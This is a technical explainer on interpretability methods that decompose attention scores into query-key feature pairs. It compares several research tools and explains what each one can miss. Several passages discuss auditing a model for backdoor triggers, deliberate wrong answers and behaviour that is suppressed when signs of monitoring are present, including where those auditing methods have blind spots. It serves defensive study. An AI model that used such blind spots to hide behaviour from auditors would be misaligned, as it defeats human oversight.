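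The weights $d_i^\top M d_j$ do not depend on any text, and Liu and Deng tested how much can be learned from them alone. They used the weights to pick features that should make a head concentrate its attention on very few key-side features. They then removed each one on a real prompt and, for comparison, removed another feature of similar size at the same token. In tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the chosen feature typically changed the head's attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the other one, depending on the model and layer. For features that should attract attention from many queries, the ratio was 9 to 37. The weights clearly identify features that steer attention, although removing a feature of this second kind typically changed the average attention from later tokens by only about 0.001.

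### Choosing which heads to read

A model has too many heads and token pairs for anyone to read every term, and most terms would be irrelevant to the behaviour under investigation. Kamath and colleagues narrow the search with an attribution graph, a diagram that links each active feature to the later features it influenced on a given prompt. The usual graphs hold attention patterns fixed, and those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) hold normalisation fixed too, so every link is linear. A link between two tokens therefore does not show which head carried the information.

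Kamath and colleagues add to each link a set of head loadings, which divide it among the heads responsible. For a source feature at token $s$ and a target feature at token $t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_{\text{source}}\; a_{\text{target}}\,\big(d_{\text{target}}^\top\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_{\text{source}}\big)\, A^h_{t,s}$$

The bracketed term measures how strongly the head's value path turns the source feature into the target feature, and $A^h_{t,s}$ is the attention weight. A head's loading is zero if it doesn't attend to token $s$, even if it could carry the information, or if it attends to $s$ but copies something unrelated.

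This formula works only if a single head connects the two features. For example, if the features are six layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer, the influence can pass through any one head or skip them all at each layer. That gives $13^6$, or about 4.8 million, routes, without counting the different tokens it could pass through. With SAEs at every layer, there are only 12 loadings to compare. However, links through MLPs are then nonlinear, whereas they are linear in graphs built from transcoders, so such a link may describe only the prompt being studied.

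An auditor can now work backwards from a suspicious output. Head loadings identify the heads that delivered the relevant information, and QK terms show which features made those heads attend to the source of that information. Finally, the auditor changes those features in the input to the heads' QK circuits, without changing the value path, and checks whether the output changes.

### What the terms revealed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

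Kamath and colleagues had to weaken the key-side features for names of aunts and uncles in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally" on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they had to weaken the features in fewer than half as many heads. The terms for one head can therefore explain that head correctly but reveal little about what would happen without it. Jermyn and colleagues had already found signs that computation is spread across heads. When they tied each of their learned attention features to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

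For the match to work, the first "Sally" token must carry the information that it is an aunt's name. An earlier group of heads put it there by attending from "Sally" to the preceding "Aunt". Their attention scores came mostly from query-side features for first names interacting with key-side features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Ge and colleagues had found the same two-step process in GPT-2, using a sentence that contained "WebM" twice. One head marked the first "M" as coming after "Web". At the second "Web", a later head matched that mark and copied the "M".

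A score can also combine several matches. In a longer version of the prompt, which ends in "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue" because "Aunt Mary Sue" appeared earlier. Query-side "Mary" features interacted with key-side features for the token after "Mary". Features for names of aunts and uncles also interacted with each other across the two tokens. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with names of aunts and uncles, were weak. If the head compared tokens on only one property, each term would be a query-side number multiplied by a key-side number, so two large matching terms would make at least one cross term large. The head must therefore have been making at least two comparisons at once, and an auditor who removed one would leave the other in place.

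In the French prompt for "The opposite of 'small' is", query-side features determine what kind of answer the model gives. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model predicted "petit" (small) and its synonyms instead of "grand" (big). Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

They also gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that retrieved the answer had large terms for a key-side "correct answer" feature. This feature interacted both with query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and with the query-side bias, so these heads tended to attend to correct answers even without the right context. The researchers then reduced the "correct answer" features on option B, either alone or while adding them to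 option A or option C. The model's answer changed, which supports their account of the mechanism. But they could not trace how the model determined which option was correct, because SAE errors hid the inputs from other tokens. An auditor who suspected a model of deliberately giving wrong answers would need to know how it made that determination.

When Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, they found that some heads compared the stated colour with "banana" directly. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this. In what they call concordance heads, the attention score's term for yellow on the query side and banana on the key side was positive, and the term for red and banana was negative. In discordance heads the signs were reversed. A true statement therefore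 made the concordance heads attend to "banana" and write the feature "plausible properties of things", while a false one made the discordance heads attend to it and write "discordant statements".

To test this, the researchers added one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No", perhaps because several checks must succeed before the model accepts a statement.

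The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without the model computing the sum first. A query-side feature for numbers separated by intervals of five interacted with the "5", and the signs of the terms reversed when the researchers replaced the 5 with a 6. They also found support that does not depend on an SAE. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ tended to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, which roughly means that the former favour similar vectors and the latter dissimilar ones.

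### The same heads on ordinary text

Each of these explanations rests on one or two prompts, which may show only a small part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows how a head behaves across a large sample of text and computes QK terms for any pair of tokens in it.

One example is an induction head that matches sounds. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. In a poem, this head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The largest QK term paired a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so it differed only in that its matching was approximate. The feature pairs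 were needed to show what the head was matching on.

Other heads were harder to read. The model's tokeniser splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second part to the first. The largest terms paired a feature for the token "1" with one for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The feature labels were accurate on every example the researchers examined, but anyone relying on those labels would have wrongly predicted strong attention for 1987. The same head also connected the parts of long words and linked line breaks to earlier line breaks, two behaviours with no obvious relation to years.

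Luger and colleagues also returned to the head that picked the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. The head attended to many kinds of content that the model had marked as relevant, for example when classifying sentiment or following a dialogue, and copied it when the model was about to repeat it. The label "answer selection" was therefore correct for the prompt that produced it but too narrow for the head. The features differed from case to case, but the head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other markers of relevant content, even though those features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

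Another head tends to attend to whatever does not belong. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as all being in one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In an article about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The QK terms explained this, because the largest one paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature that an earlier head had written onto "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. But replacing it with other African countries also cut the weight, to a median of 0.27, so being a different country from Zambia accounts for only part of the original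 attention.

### From terms to rules

Rules that predict a head's behaviour on any text would be more useful to an auditor than a list of terms for one prompt. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* describes an attempt to derive such rules automatically for GPT-2 small. The researchers trained an SAE on each head's output and tried to predict when the SAE's features would be active.

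They considered three kinds of rule. In a skip-gram rule, a key-side feature followed at some distance by a query-side feature promotes an output. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. An absence rule suppresses an output, as when "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely. A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One head in the first layer, for instance, had a feature that responded more strongly the more often "games" appeared.

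The dictionary of input features had 24,576 entries, which allows about 604 million pairs. For each output feature, the researchers kept the 100 key-side features that promoted it most through the value path, and for each of those, the 100 query-side features with the highest weights. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by how much the output feature responded to small changes in each pair's contribution. They then used the top-ranked pairs as skip-gram rules, predicting that the output feature would be active if any one rule matched. About 100 rules were enough to describe most output features well. Ranking by response caught more of the activations with fewer rules, but also produced more false positives.

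The fit was worse in higher layers, and the test was fairly lenient in every layer. It used the texts that activated a feature most strongly as positive examples and random inactive texts as negative ones. Few of the negative examples would have resembled the positive ones, so the test hardly penalised rules that were too broad.

Absence rules show why skip-gram rules alone are not enough. One output feature was active at the end of web addresses, and its main rule paired "://" with a later "com". The word "twitter" had a higher weight with "com" than "://" did (0.097 against 0.079), so it drew attention away from "://", but it contributed slightly negatively to the output feature. The feature detected web addresses except those containing "twitter". Reading the texts that activate the feature most would not reveal this exception, because it never appears among them.

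The researchers found competing features of this kind for over a quarter of first-layer output features, and more often in higher layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the competing feature, and the output feature was less active in those texts on average. Adding the competing word to the start of a text lowered the activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. If a sign of monitoring suppressed a harmful behaviour by drawing attention away from the behaviour's trigger, that would also be an absence rule. An auditor who collected only examples of the behaviour would miss it.

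Some heads do not fit any of these rules. Each rule works only if one feature per token determines the attention score, but a negative term for two positions that are too far apart might outweigh a positive term for "if" and "then". The score then depends on all the terms together, and no single pair predicts it.

### Errors, biases, position and labels

The expansion would be exact even with a useless SAE, because whatever the features fail to capture ends up in $R$, so the size of $R$ is worth checking before interpreting the other terms. Errors on the two sides compound. If features and bias supply 90% of what the head reads from each token, the terms without an error make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score. The figure could be much lower for a given head, since SAE training minimises the error over the whole residual stream, not specifically in the directions that head reads. Lee and colleagues,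 who decompose scores with a few subspaces per head instead of a large dictionary, also report how much of each score their components leave unexplained.

Bias terms are easy to misread. The interaction between a query-side feature and the key-side bias adds the same amount to every candidate token's score, unless the head uses rotary embeddings. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output, so this term can top the list without affecting attention. The interaction between the query-side bias and a key-side feature does affect attention, because only some tokens have the feature. Ge and colleagues found a GPT-2 head that attends to square brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a bias term. Measuring activations from a nonzero baseline would also move part of each QK term into the bias terms without changing the score.

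Kamath and colleagues hold normalisation fixed for the prompt, so their terms add up to the real score. But removing a feature changes how much the model rescales the rest, so the remaining terms may no longer give the correct score. If removing query-side feature 1 in the example above shortened the query token's vector by 20%, normalisation would enlarge what remained by a factor of 1.25, and the score would be 0.5 instead of the predicted 0.4.

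Liu and Deng avoid using prompts by normalising each feature separately, which is an approximation. They defend it by showing that the resulting ranking of features closely matches the ranking without any normalisation, with average correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 across eight layers of Gemma-2-9B. But this check compares two simplifications with each other, so it doesn't show that the rankings would hold under the rescaling that the model applies when it runs on text.

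Rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, which inserts a matrix that depends on the distance between the tokens:

$$S_{t,s} = \frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top\, \mathcal{R}_{t-s}\, W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt d}$$

For a given pair of tokens, the score is still bilinear and its terms still add up, but the weight between two features now changes with the distance between the tokens. If both features were aligned and affected only one rotating plane, a term of 3.0 would fall to 1.5 at a rotation of 60° and to −3.0 at 180°. Real heads combine many planes that rotate at different speeds. GPT-2 instead adds position information to the residual stream, where Ge and colleagues could treat it as a separate part of the sum. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in induction for later work, although a head that finds the word "aunt" twice in a text presumably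 needs to attend more to the recent occurrence.

Even if the terms are correct, the features in the largest terms may be the hardest to label. Liu and Deng classified a feature as semantic if it promoted a coherent group of output tokens. In the Gemma models, semantic features generally had lower attention scores than the others, and relatively few were among the highest-scoring features. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognised particular input tokens could have higher scores than the rest. A feature that promotes no coherent group of tokens may still have a clear meaning in context.

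The terms also depend on how finely the SAE divides the model's activations. A larger dictionary may replace one feature with several that are active together, and Liu and Deng show that each then receives only a share of the original weight. If ten equal parts replaced query-side feature 1 and another ten replaced key-side feature 1, the term of 3.0 would become 100 terms of 0.03. They would still add up to 3.0, but the 0.4 term would now rank first. Unless the auditor regrouped the parts, the pair responsible for most of the score would look negligible.

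## Reducing the number of pairs to examine

If an SAE has 16,384 features, each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads could pair any feature on the query side with any feature on the key side, which makes about 268 million pairs per head. Only active features contribute on a given prompt, but with 100 active features per token and 1,000 tokens, each head still has about 500,000 pairs of tokens with 10,000 terms each, or 5 billion terms.

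A computer can sort the 10,000 terms for one pair of tokens almost instantly, which is enough to explain an attention decision an auditor has already found. To learn what a head might do on text nobody has tried, the auditor needs a short list of feature pairs for the whole head.

Keeping only the largest terms is unreliable. If the 100 largest terms add 3 to a score and the other 9,900 average 0.0005 each, the small terms together add almost 5. A large term may also have no effect on attention, as with some of the bias terms.

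Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried a screen of this kind on GPT-2 small. They approximated each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, which gave every head query-side and key-side units to use in place of SAE features. In each head they took the 16 units with the largest weights on each side, compared all 256 pairs and tested the five strongest on three prompts. In the clearest result, from one head on "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked", one pair lowered the score of "When" and raised the scores of most later words. Removing the pair's query-side unit moved attention sharply towards "When", as expected from that unit's terms. However, this removed every term involving the unit, not only the one pair, and the result was a single case out of 2,160 checks. The screen would also miss units with small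 weights and large activations.

Liu and Deng account for competition between keys without using any text. They treat each feature in the dictionary as if it were a token, calculate its score with every other feature and apply the softmax. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten key-side features receive over 95% of its simulated attention. An auditor could then examine ten partners for that feature instead of 16,384. But in real text, each token has many features at once and competes only with the other tokens in the prompt, so the features that receive the most attention may differ from those in the simulation.

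### Learning which pairs to keep

In 2024, two researchers trained a mask to remove unimportant feature pairs from GPT-2 small, which Lee and colleagues list among earlier work on the problem. They began with two small networks similar to transcoders. One produced the queries for all 12 heads of a layer and the other produced the keys, each using a dictionary of 2,400 features. The researchers trained the networks mainly to reproduce the attention weights. Much of the variation in attention scores is among low scores, which the softmax turns into weights near zero, so reproducing every query and key would have used up features on differences that barely affect attention. In the trained networks, only 14 to 20 query features and 14 to 20 key features were active per token.

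These features give a table of weights $m^h_{ij}$, one for each query-side feature $i$, key-side feature $j$ and head $h$. The researchers multiplied every entry by a mask value $c^h_{ij}$, which started at 1. Leaving out bias terms, the score became

$$S^h_{t,s} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\, c^h_{ij}\, m^h_{ij}$$

They then trained the mask values to keep the attention weights close to the original ones while making as many mask values as possible zero. The table for one layer had 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 entries, or about 69 million. Between 25,000 and 51,000 entries remained, depending on the layer, and they still reproduced the attention weights well.

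Most of this reduction comes from dead features, so it is weak evidence about attention. Between 80% and 95% of the features in each dictionary had died, meaning that they were no longer active on any text, and a mask can drop their pairs without losing anything. If 90% of the features on each side are dead, 99% of the pairs in the table include at least one dead feature. The researchers acknowledged this problem and reported that the mask removed 80–90% of the pairs between live features, which is a much smaller reduction but still useful.

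Some of the surviving pairs were interpretable. In two heads that attend to names in the "Mary and John" task, the most active pair linked a query-side feature for words that often precede names with a feature for names. Another query-side feature, active on titles, interacted with the same name feature. One feature that was active on much of the text made heads attend to its start, which may be how the model turns off a head when it isn't needed. Many other pairs remained unexplained. The method also needs the full table before it can remove any pairs. With 16,384 features and 12 heads, the table would have 3.2 billion entries per layer.

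### Decomposing the weights instead

One of the two researchers later worked on a method that finds the interacting parts in the model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

$$W_Q \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top, \qquad W_K \approx \sum_{c'} u'_{c'}\, v'^{\top}_{c'}$$

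They train the subcomponents so that the model needs only a few of them for any given input. It must also be possible to remove the rest in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The attention score is again a sum over pairs. Leaving out the scaling and with $\mathcal{R}_{t-s}$ for the rotary position embedding,

$$S_{t,s} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c^\top x_t)\,\big(u_c^\top\, \mathcal{R}_{t-s}\, u'_{c'}\big)\,(v'^{\top}_{c'} x_s)$$

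In one layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, only 15 query-side and 48 key-side subcomponents were in use. That leaves 720 pairs, which the layer's six heads share, so an auditor could examine every one.

One of these pairs explained much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. Its query-side subcomponent was important on 96.7% of tokens and its key-side subcomponent on 99.8%, and the two interacted strongly at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query-side subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query-side subcomponent made no visible difference. A separate list of pairs for each head would have described the same mechanism several times.

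The number of subcomponents also depends less on the auditor's settings than the number of SAE features does. When the researchers varied the available capacity from half to four times the original, the whole model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents. The transcoders they trained for comparison used almost all of their available capacity.

But subcomponents that the method marks as unimportant can still matter together. After 20 steps of adversarial search over how to remove them, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the two sets of predictions had almost nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but an auditor still can't assume that subcomponents missing from the list are harmless.

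The threshold for counting a subcomponent as in use could also hide a rare trigger. The method scores each subcomponent's importance between 0 and 1 on every token, and the counts of 15 and 48 include only subcomponents whose average score is above one in a million. They would exclude a subcomponent that was essential on one token in ten million and irrelevant on all others.

### Contrastive covariance

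In Lee and colleagues' method, the auditor chooses a property, such as whether an item belongs to the category in the prompt's question. The method then finds the directions a head uses to compare that property, without listing any pairs.

Suppose the head's queries and keys each consist of a part that depends on the chosen property, $z_1$, and a part that depends on everything else, $z_2$:

$$q = G_1 z_1 + G_2 z_2, \qquad k = H_1 z'_1 + H_2 z'_2$$

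The matrices $G$ and $H$ describe how the head represents each part, and primes mark the key's values. Multiplying out $q k^\top$ gives four terms:

$$G_1 z_1 z_1'^{\top} H_1^\top + G_1 z_1 z_2'^{\top} H_2^\top + G_2 z_2 z_1'^{\top} H_1^\top + G_2 z_2 z_2'^{\top} H_2^\top$$

The auditor averages this product over many examples in which the property matches between query and key, and again over examples in which it doesn't. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and have mean zero, the two middle terms average to zero. The last term is the same in both sets as long as everything except the chosen property stays the same. Subtracting one average from the other therefore leaves only the part due to the match:

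$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}] = G_1\Big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]\Big) H_1^\top$$

If the property has only two values, +1 and −1, the bracket is 1 − (−1) = 2, so $\Delta C$ is twice the product of one query-side direction and one key-side direction.

For more complicated properties, a singular value decomposition (SVD) separates the directions. In the decomposition $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^\top$, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular query directions, the columns of $V$ are their partner key directions, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure the strength of each pair. Lee and colleagues keep the fewest pairs that account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. The number of pairs kept is the rank of the property in the head.

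They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a given category from a list. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank 1, so five directions on each side covered all five. To test these directions, the researchers took the key of an item in the requested category and the key of another item, and swapped the two keys' components along them. Attention moved towards the other item much more than when they swapped components along five random directions. Some attention didn't move, so the head must also have been using something that the five directions missed.

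Another test used prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then asked which box held one of them. A model can find the answer by the object's order in the list or by its identity, which Lee and colleagues call lexical. The order part usually had rank 2 or 3, and the identity part 9 or 10. Swapping either part between two keys moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. The researchers also ran both kinds of intervention on Qwen 3 4B.

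An auditor can use the same directions to split up an attention score. The method takes the part of the query that represents order, then the part of the remainder that represents identity, and calculates how much each contributes to each token's score. The rest of the score is unexplained. In one example, identity contributed more than order, and the head also gave some wrong boxes a high score on one property or the other. The final attention weights could hide this mistake. If the two sets of directions overlap, the method attributes the overlap to whichever property the auditor removes first.

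An auditor could use this to test a specific suspicion, such as whether a head attends to signs of monitoring when the model is about to do something forbidden. The result depends on the choice of examples. If the prompts with signs of monitoring are also more formal, $\Delta C$ will include formality. The auditor will also miss any property that nobody thinks to test.

### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

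An auditor with no suspicion to test can apply the SVD to the head's own weights. Writing $M = W_Q^\top W_K/\sqrt d$ as before,

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad S_{t,s} = \sum_k (x_t^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Each query-side direction $u_k$ interacts with exactly one key-side direction $v_k$, so there are no cross terms. The sum has at most one term per head dimension, and each head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions. The model's 144 heads together have 9,216 pairs of directions. Finding them requires neither an SAE nor any text.

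The SVD works on any matrix, including a random one, so its directions may not mean anything. They must also be perpendicular, and features generally aren't. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when singular vectors align with features. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one head, which had to attend whenever one particular feature was on the query side and another was on the key side. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along the two features.

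They also proved a general result for a head that looks for one pair of features, $f$ on the query side and $g$ on the key side. If $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ measure how much the features on each side overlap with one another, the trained head has

$$u_1 \propto \Sigma_X^{-1} f, \qquad v_1 \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1} g$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the overlap matrices only change the length, so the singular vectors match the features exactly. GPT-2's features are not spread evenly, but when the researchers made their toy features about as uneven, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors was still above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. With 20 pairs to detect, the model made the relevant features nearly perpendicular, and each got its own singular vector.

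Testing this in a real model is harder because nobody knows its true features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested a consequence instead. If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for most of the attention a head gives to a token. They compared the token's score with the average score of the other tokens, because only differences affect the softmax. In heads that Pythia-160M uses for the "Mary and John" task, one to four singular vectors were typically enough. Randomly rotated vectors showed no such concentration, so the concentration doesn't come merely from a few large singular values.

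This way of counting can make a head look simpler than it is, because it stops as soon as the terms add up to at least the total. If the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −1, the total is 4 and the first term alone is enough, although two others are nearly as large. A separate measure of concentration supports the general finding, but the finding did not hold for every head. In several heads, some of the largest contributions came from the smallest singular values, so an auditor who kept only the largest singular values would have missed those contributions.

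### From singular vectors to circuits

Singular vectors show which directions a head compares, but not which earlier parts of the model wrote information in those directions. *Pinpointing attention-causal communication in language models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a method for finding both. For a head that attended from one token to another, the method looked for a few directions and a few earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending to that token. It chose the directions and the components separately, and used a linear substitute for the softmax.

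*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved on both points with a method called ACC++. It estimates how much every combination of one earlier component and one singular vector contributes to the actual attention weight. It then removes the combinations in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that supplied the information traces a circuit back through the model from a single run.

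The resulting circuits are much smaller. For the "Mary and John" task in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of links fell from 7,086 to 215. Most links used only one singular vector. To check whether the links were interpretable, Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the texts where it was strongest, then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. It did for 63% of the links in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Even a vague description can pass this test, so an auditor of Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, would still have had no usable description for most of the links.

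The circuits also changed with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2, one head that copies the right name relied on a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair" when that name came second, and on more general signs of sentence structure when it came first. An auditor who shortened the list of pairs using only one kind of sentence would have missed the other mechanism.

ACC++ explains only attention that occurs, so it would miss a sign of monitoring that keeps a head from attending to a trigger. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write the information that a head uses.

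### More comparisons than dimensions

A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 perpendicular directions on each side. If it compares more than 64 properties, some must share dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a head with two dimensions matches three properties, represented by directions 120° apart. If a match scores 10, a mismatch scores −5, because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. The table of QK terms then has nine nonzero entries, although the head makes only three comparisons. The six mismatches hardly matter. Given one token with each property, the head puts over 99.99% of its attention on the match, and would do so even if the mismatches scored 0.

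A learned mask could therefore remove the six mismatches and find the three comparisons. An SVD could not, because it returns only two perpendicular pairs of directions. The two singular values are also equal in this symmetrical example, so any two perpendicular directions would work equally well.

If the auditor chose one of the properties in advance, contrastive covariance would find the right direction for it. But removing that direction from the keys would also reduce the score for matching either of the other properties from 10 to 7.5, so an intervention meant to test one comparison would disturb all three. In Lee and colleagues' own toy model, the method recovered the correct rank of two properties only while the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the head compressed the properties, and parts of one interacted with parts of the other.

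Nobody knows how common this is in large models, and Lee and colleagues leave the question open. When Franco, Loughridge and Crovella gave their toy attention head more feature pairs than dimensions, most singular vectors still matched a feature, but the least important features tended to share a singular vector.

### Finding a rare pair

The pair of features an auditor most wants to find may almost never occur together, as with a backdoor's trigger and the request it unlocks.

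| Method | What the auditor supplies | Cost | Coverage | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | ordinary text | training two dictionaries and a mask for each layer | pairs used in that text | pairs too rare to affect the average error |
| Weight subcomponents | ordinary text | training a decomposition of the whole model | all heads in a layer at once | subcomponents that seldom matter |
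| Contrastive covariance | a property and matching examples | running a few thousand prompts | the chosen property | anything the auditor didn't think of |
| Singular vectors | nothing, or a prompt for tracing | one SVD per head | the whole attention score | features that share a direction or spread over several |

A learned mask is the worst choice here because its training removes rare pairs. Suppose a pair occurs on one token in a million, and leaving it out adds 2 to the error on that token. The average error rises by only 0.000002, so even a tiny reward for removing entries would remove the pair. The masked model would still reproduce the attention weights almost perfectly on ordinary text, so the auditor would see no sign that anything was missing. Adding examples of suspected triggers to the training text would help, but only with triggers the auditor had guessed.

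Contrastive covariance can be used on rare triggers because the auditor can write as many examples as needed. But the auditor must guess which property the trigger depends on. If the examples all lack some other necessary part of the trigger, the head might never attend, and the difference between the averages could be close to zero.

The SVD cannot drop a rare pair, because it uses no text and its terms always add up to the full score, but the pair can be hard to recognise. In the toy model, the features that mattered most in training were the first to get their own singular vectors, so a comparison that was rarely useful in training may have to share singular vectors with others. It might then appear as a small part of several directions whose strongest examples are all harmless.

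An auditor who has a prompt that triggers the behaviour can read its QK terms directly. Without one, the SVD is the safest starting point, and contrastive covariance can then test any suspicions it raises. If the auditor uses a mask to make the result easier to read, it is worth keeping the discarded entries and checking how much they contribute on any new prompt that looks suspicious.

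## Interactions that arise after the score

QK terms add exactly in the attention score. The softmax then turns the score into a share of attention, and the value path multiplies that share by the information the token carries. Two features that only add in the score can therefore interact in the head's output, and two heads that each do something simple can interact in the model's answer.

### From scores to attention weights

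The toy score of 3.6 included one term of 3.0 and another of 0.4. If the only other token has a score of 3.4, the attention weight is 0.55. Removing the 3.0 term reduces it to 0.06, removing the 0.4 term reduces it to 0.45, and removing both reduces it to 0.04. The interaction is 0.55 − 0.45 − 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.08. The smaller term adds 0.10 to the weight when the larger one is present and only 0.02 when it is absent.

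If the other token's score were 0, the interaction would be −0.08. The sign depends on how much attention the token already has. For two small terms $c_1$ and $c_2$ that both add to a token's score $S$, the interaction in its attention weight $A$ is approximately

$$c_1 c_2\,\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial S^2} = c_1 c_2\,A(1-A)(1-2A)$$

however many other tokens there are. Positive terms reinforce each other while the token has less than half of the attention, and partly substitute for each other once it has more.

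Terms at different tokens interact too. If $c_1$ adds to the score of token $s$ and $c_2$ to the score of token $r$, their interaction in the weight of $s$ is approximately

$$-\,c_1 c_2\,A_s A_r (1-2A_s)$$

A sign of monitoring on one token can thus weaken the effect of a trigger on another, even though no QK term contains both features. Kamath and colleagues' method lists the terms for every token, including negative ones, but an auditor still has to search the lists by hand for the inhibitory effects that matter.

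The interaction disappears if the auditor measures $\log(A_s/A_r)$ instead, because this equals $S_s - S_r$. The log ratio is a sensible way to explain why a head attends more to one token than another, but it doesn't describe the head's output, which depends on the attention weights themselves.

When a token already has nearly all the attention, even a large term can seem unimportant. If the other token's score is −2, the weight is 0.996, and removing the 3.0 term lowers it only to 0.931. Gradients underestimate even this small effect. Many circuit searches use attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output and so avoids a separate run for every component. Here the gradient predicts a fall of 0.011, but the real fall is 0.065. *AtP* (2024) corrects this by recalculating the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and using the gradient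 only for the rest of the model. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two runs of the model. The method still changes one query or key at a time, so it can't measure what happens when two change together.

### Query, key and value

What a head contributes to a later feature with direction $u$ is

$$\sum_{s} A_{t,s} \sum_k a_{k,s}\; u^\top W_O W_V\, d_k$$

The attention weight $A_{t,s}$ depends on query-side and key-side features. The inner sum depends on value-side features, which are the features at token $s$ that the value path reads. The formula multiplies the attention weight by the inner sum, so a query-side, a key-side and a value-side feature have a third-order interaction.

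In the toy example, query-side feature 1 and key-side feature 1 produced the 3.0 term. Suppose the same token also has a value-side feature that would add 2 to some later feature if the token received all the attention, and the other token's score stays at 3.4. With all three features present, the head adds 1.10. It adds 0.11 without the key-side feature, 0.09 without the query-side feature, 0.09 without either, and nothing without the value-side feature. The third-order interaction is 1.10 − 0.11 − 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99. No pair has an interaction above 0.02 when the third feature is absent, so an auditor who started from an empty background and measured only pairwise interactions would miss almost all of the effect.

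The feature that attracts a head's attention can differ from the one the head copies. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* gives the example of an output feature that is active after adjectives. Features for position would make the head attend to the previous token, and features for meaning would determine what it copied from there. A list of QK terms would then include only the position features.

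Competition between tokens can also produce counting. Suppose a head divides its attention equally among $n$ tokens that each promote an output feature by 1 and $m$ tokens that each suppress it by 1. The net contribution is $(n-m)/(n+m)$, which is positive only if the promoting tokens outnumber the suppressing ones, even though no single feature represents a count.

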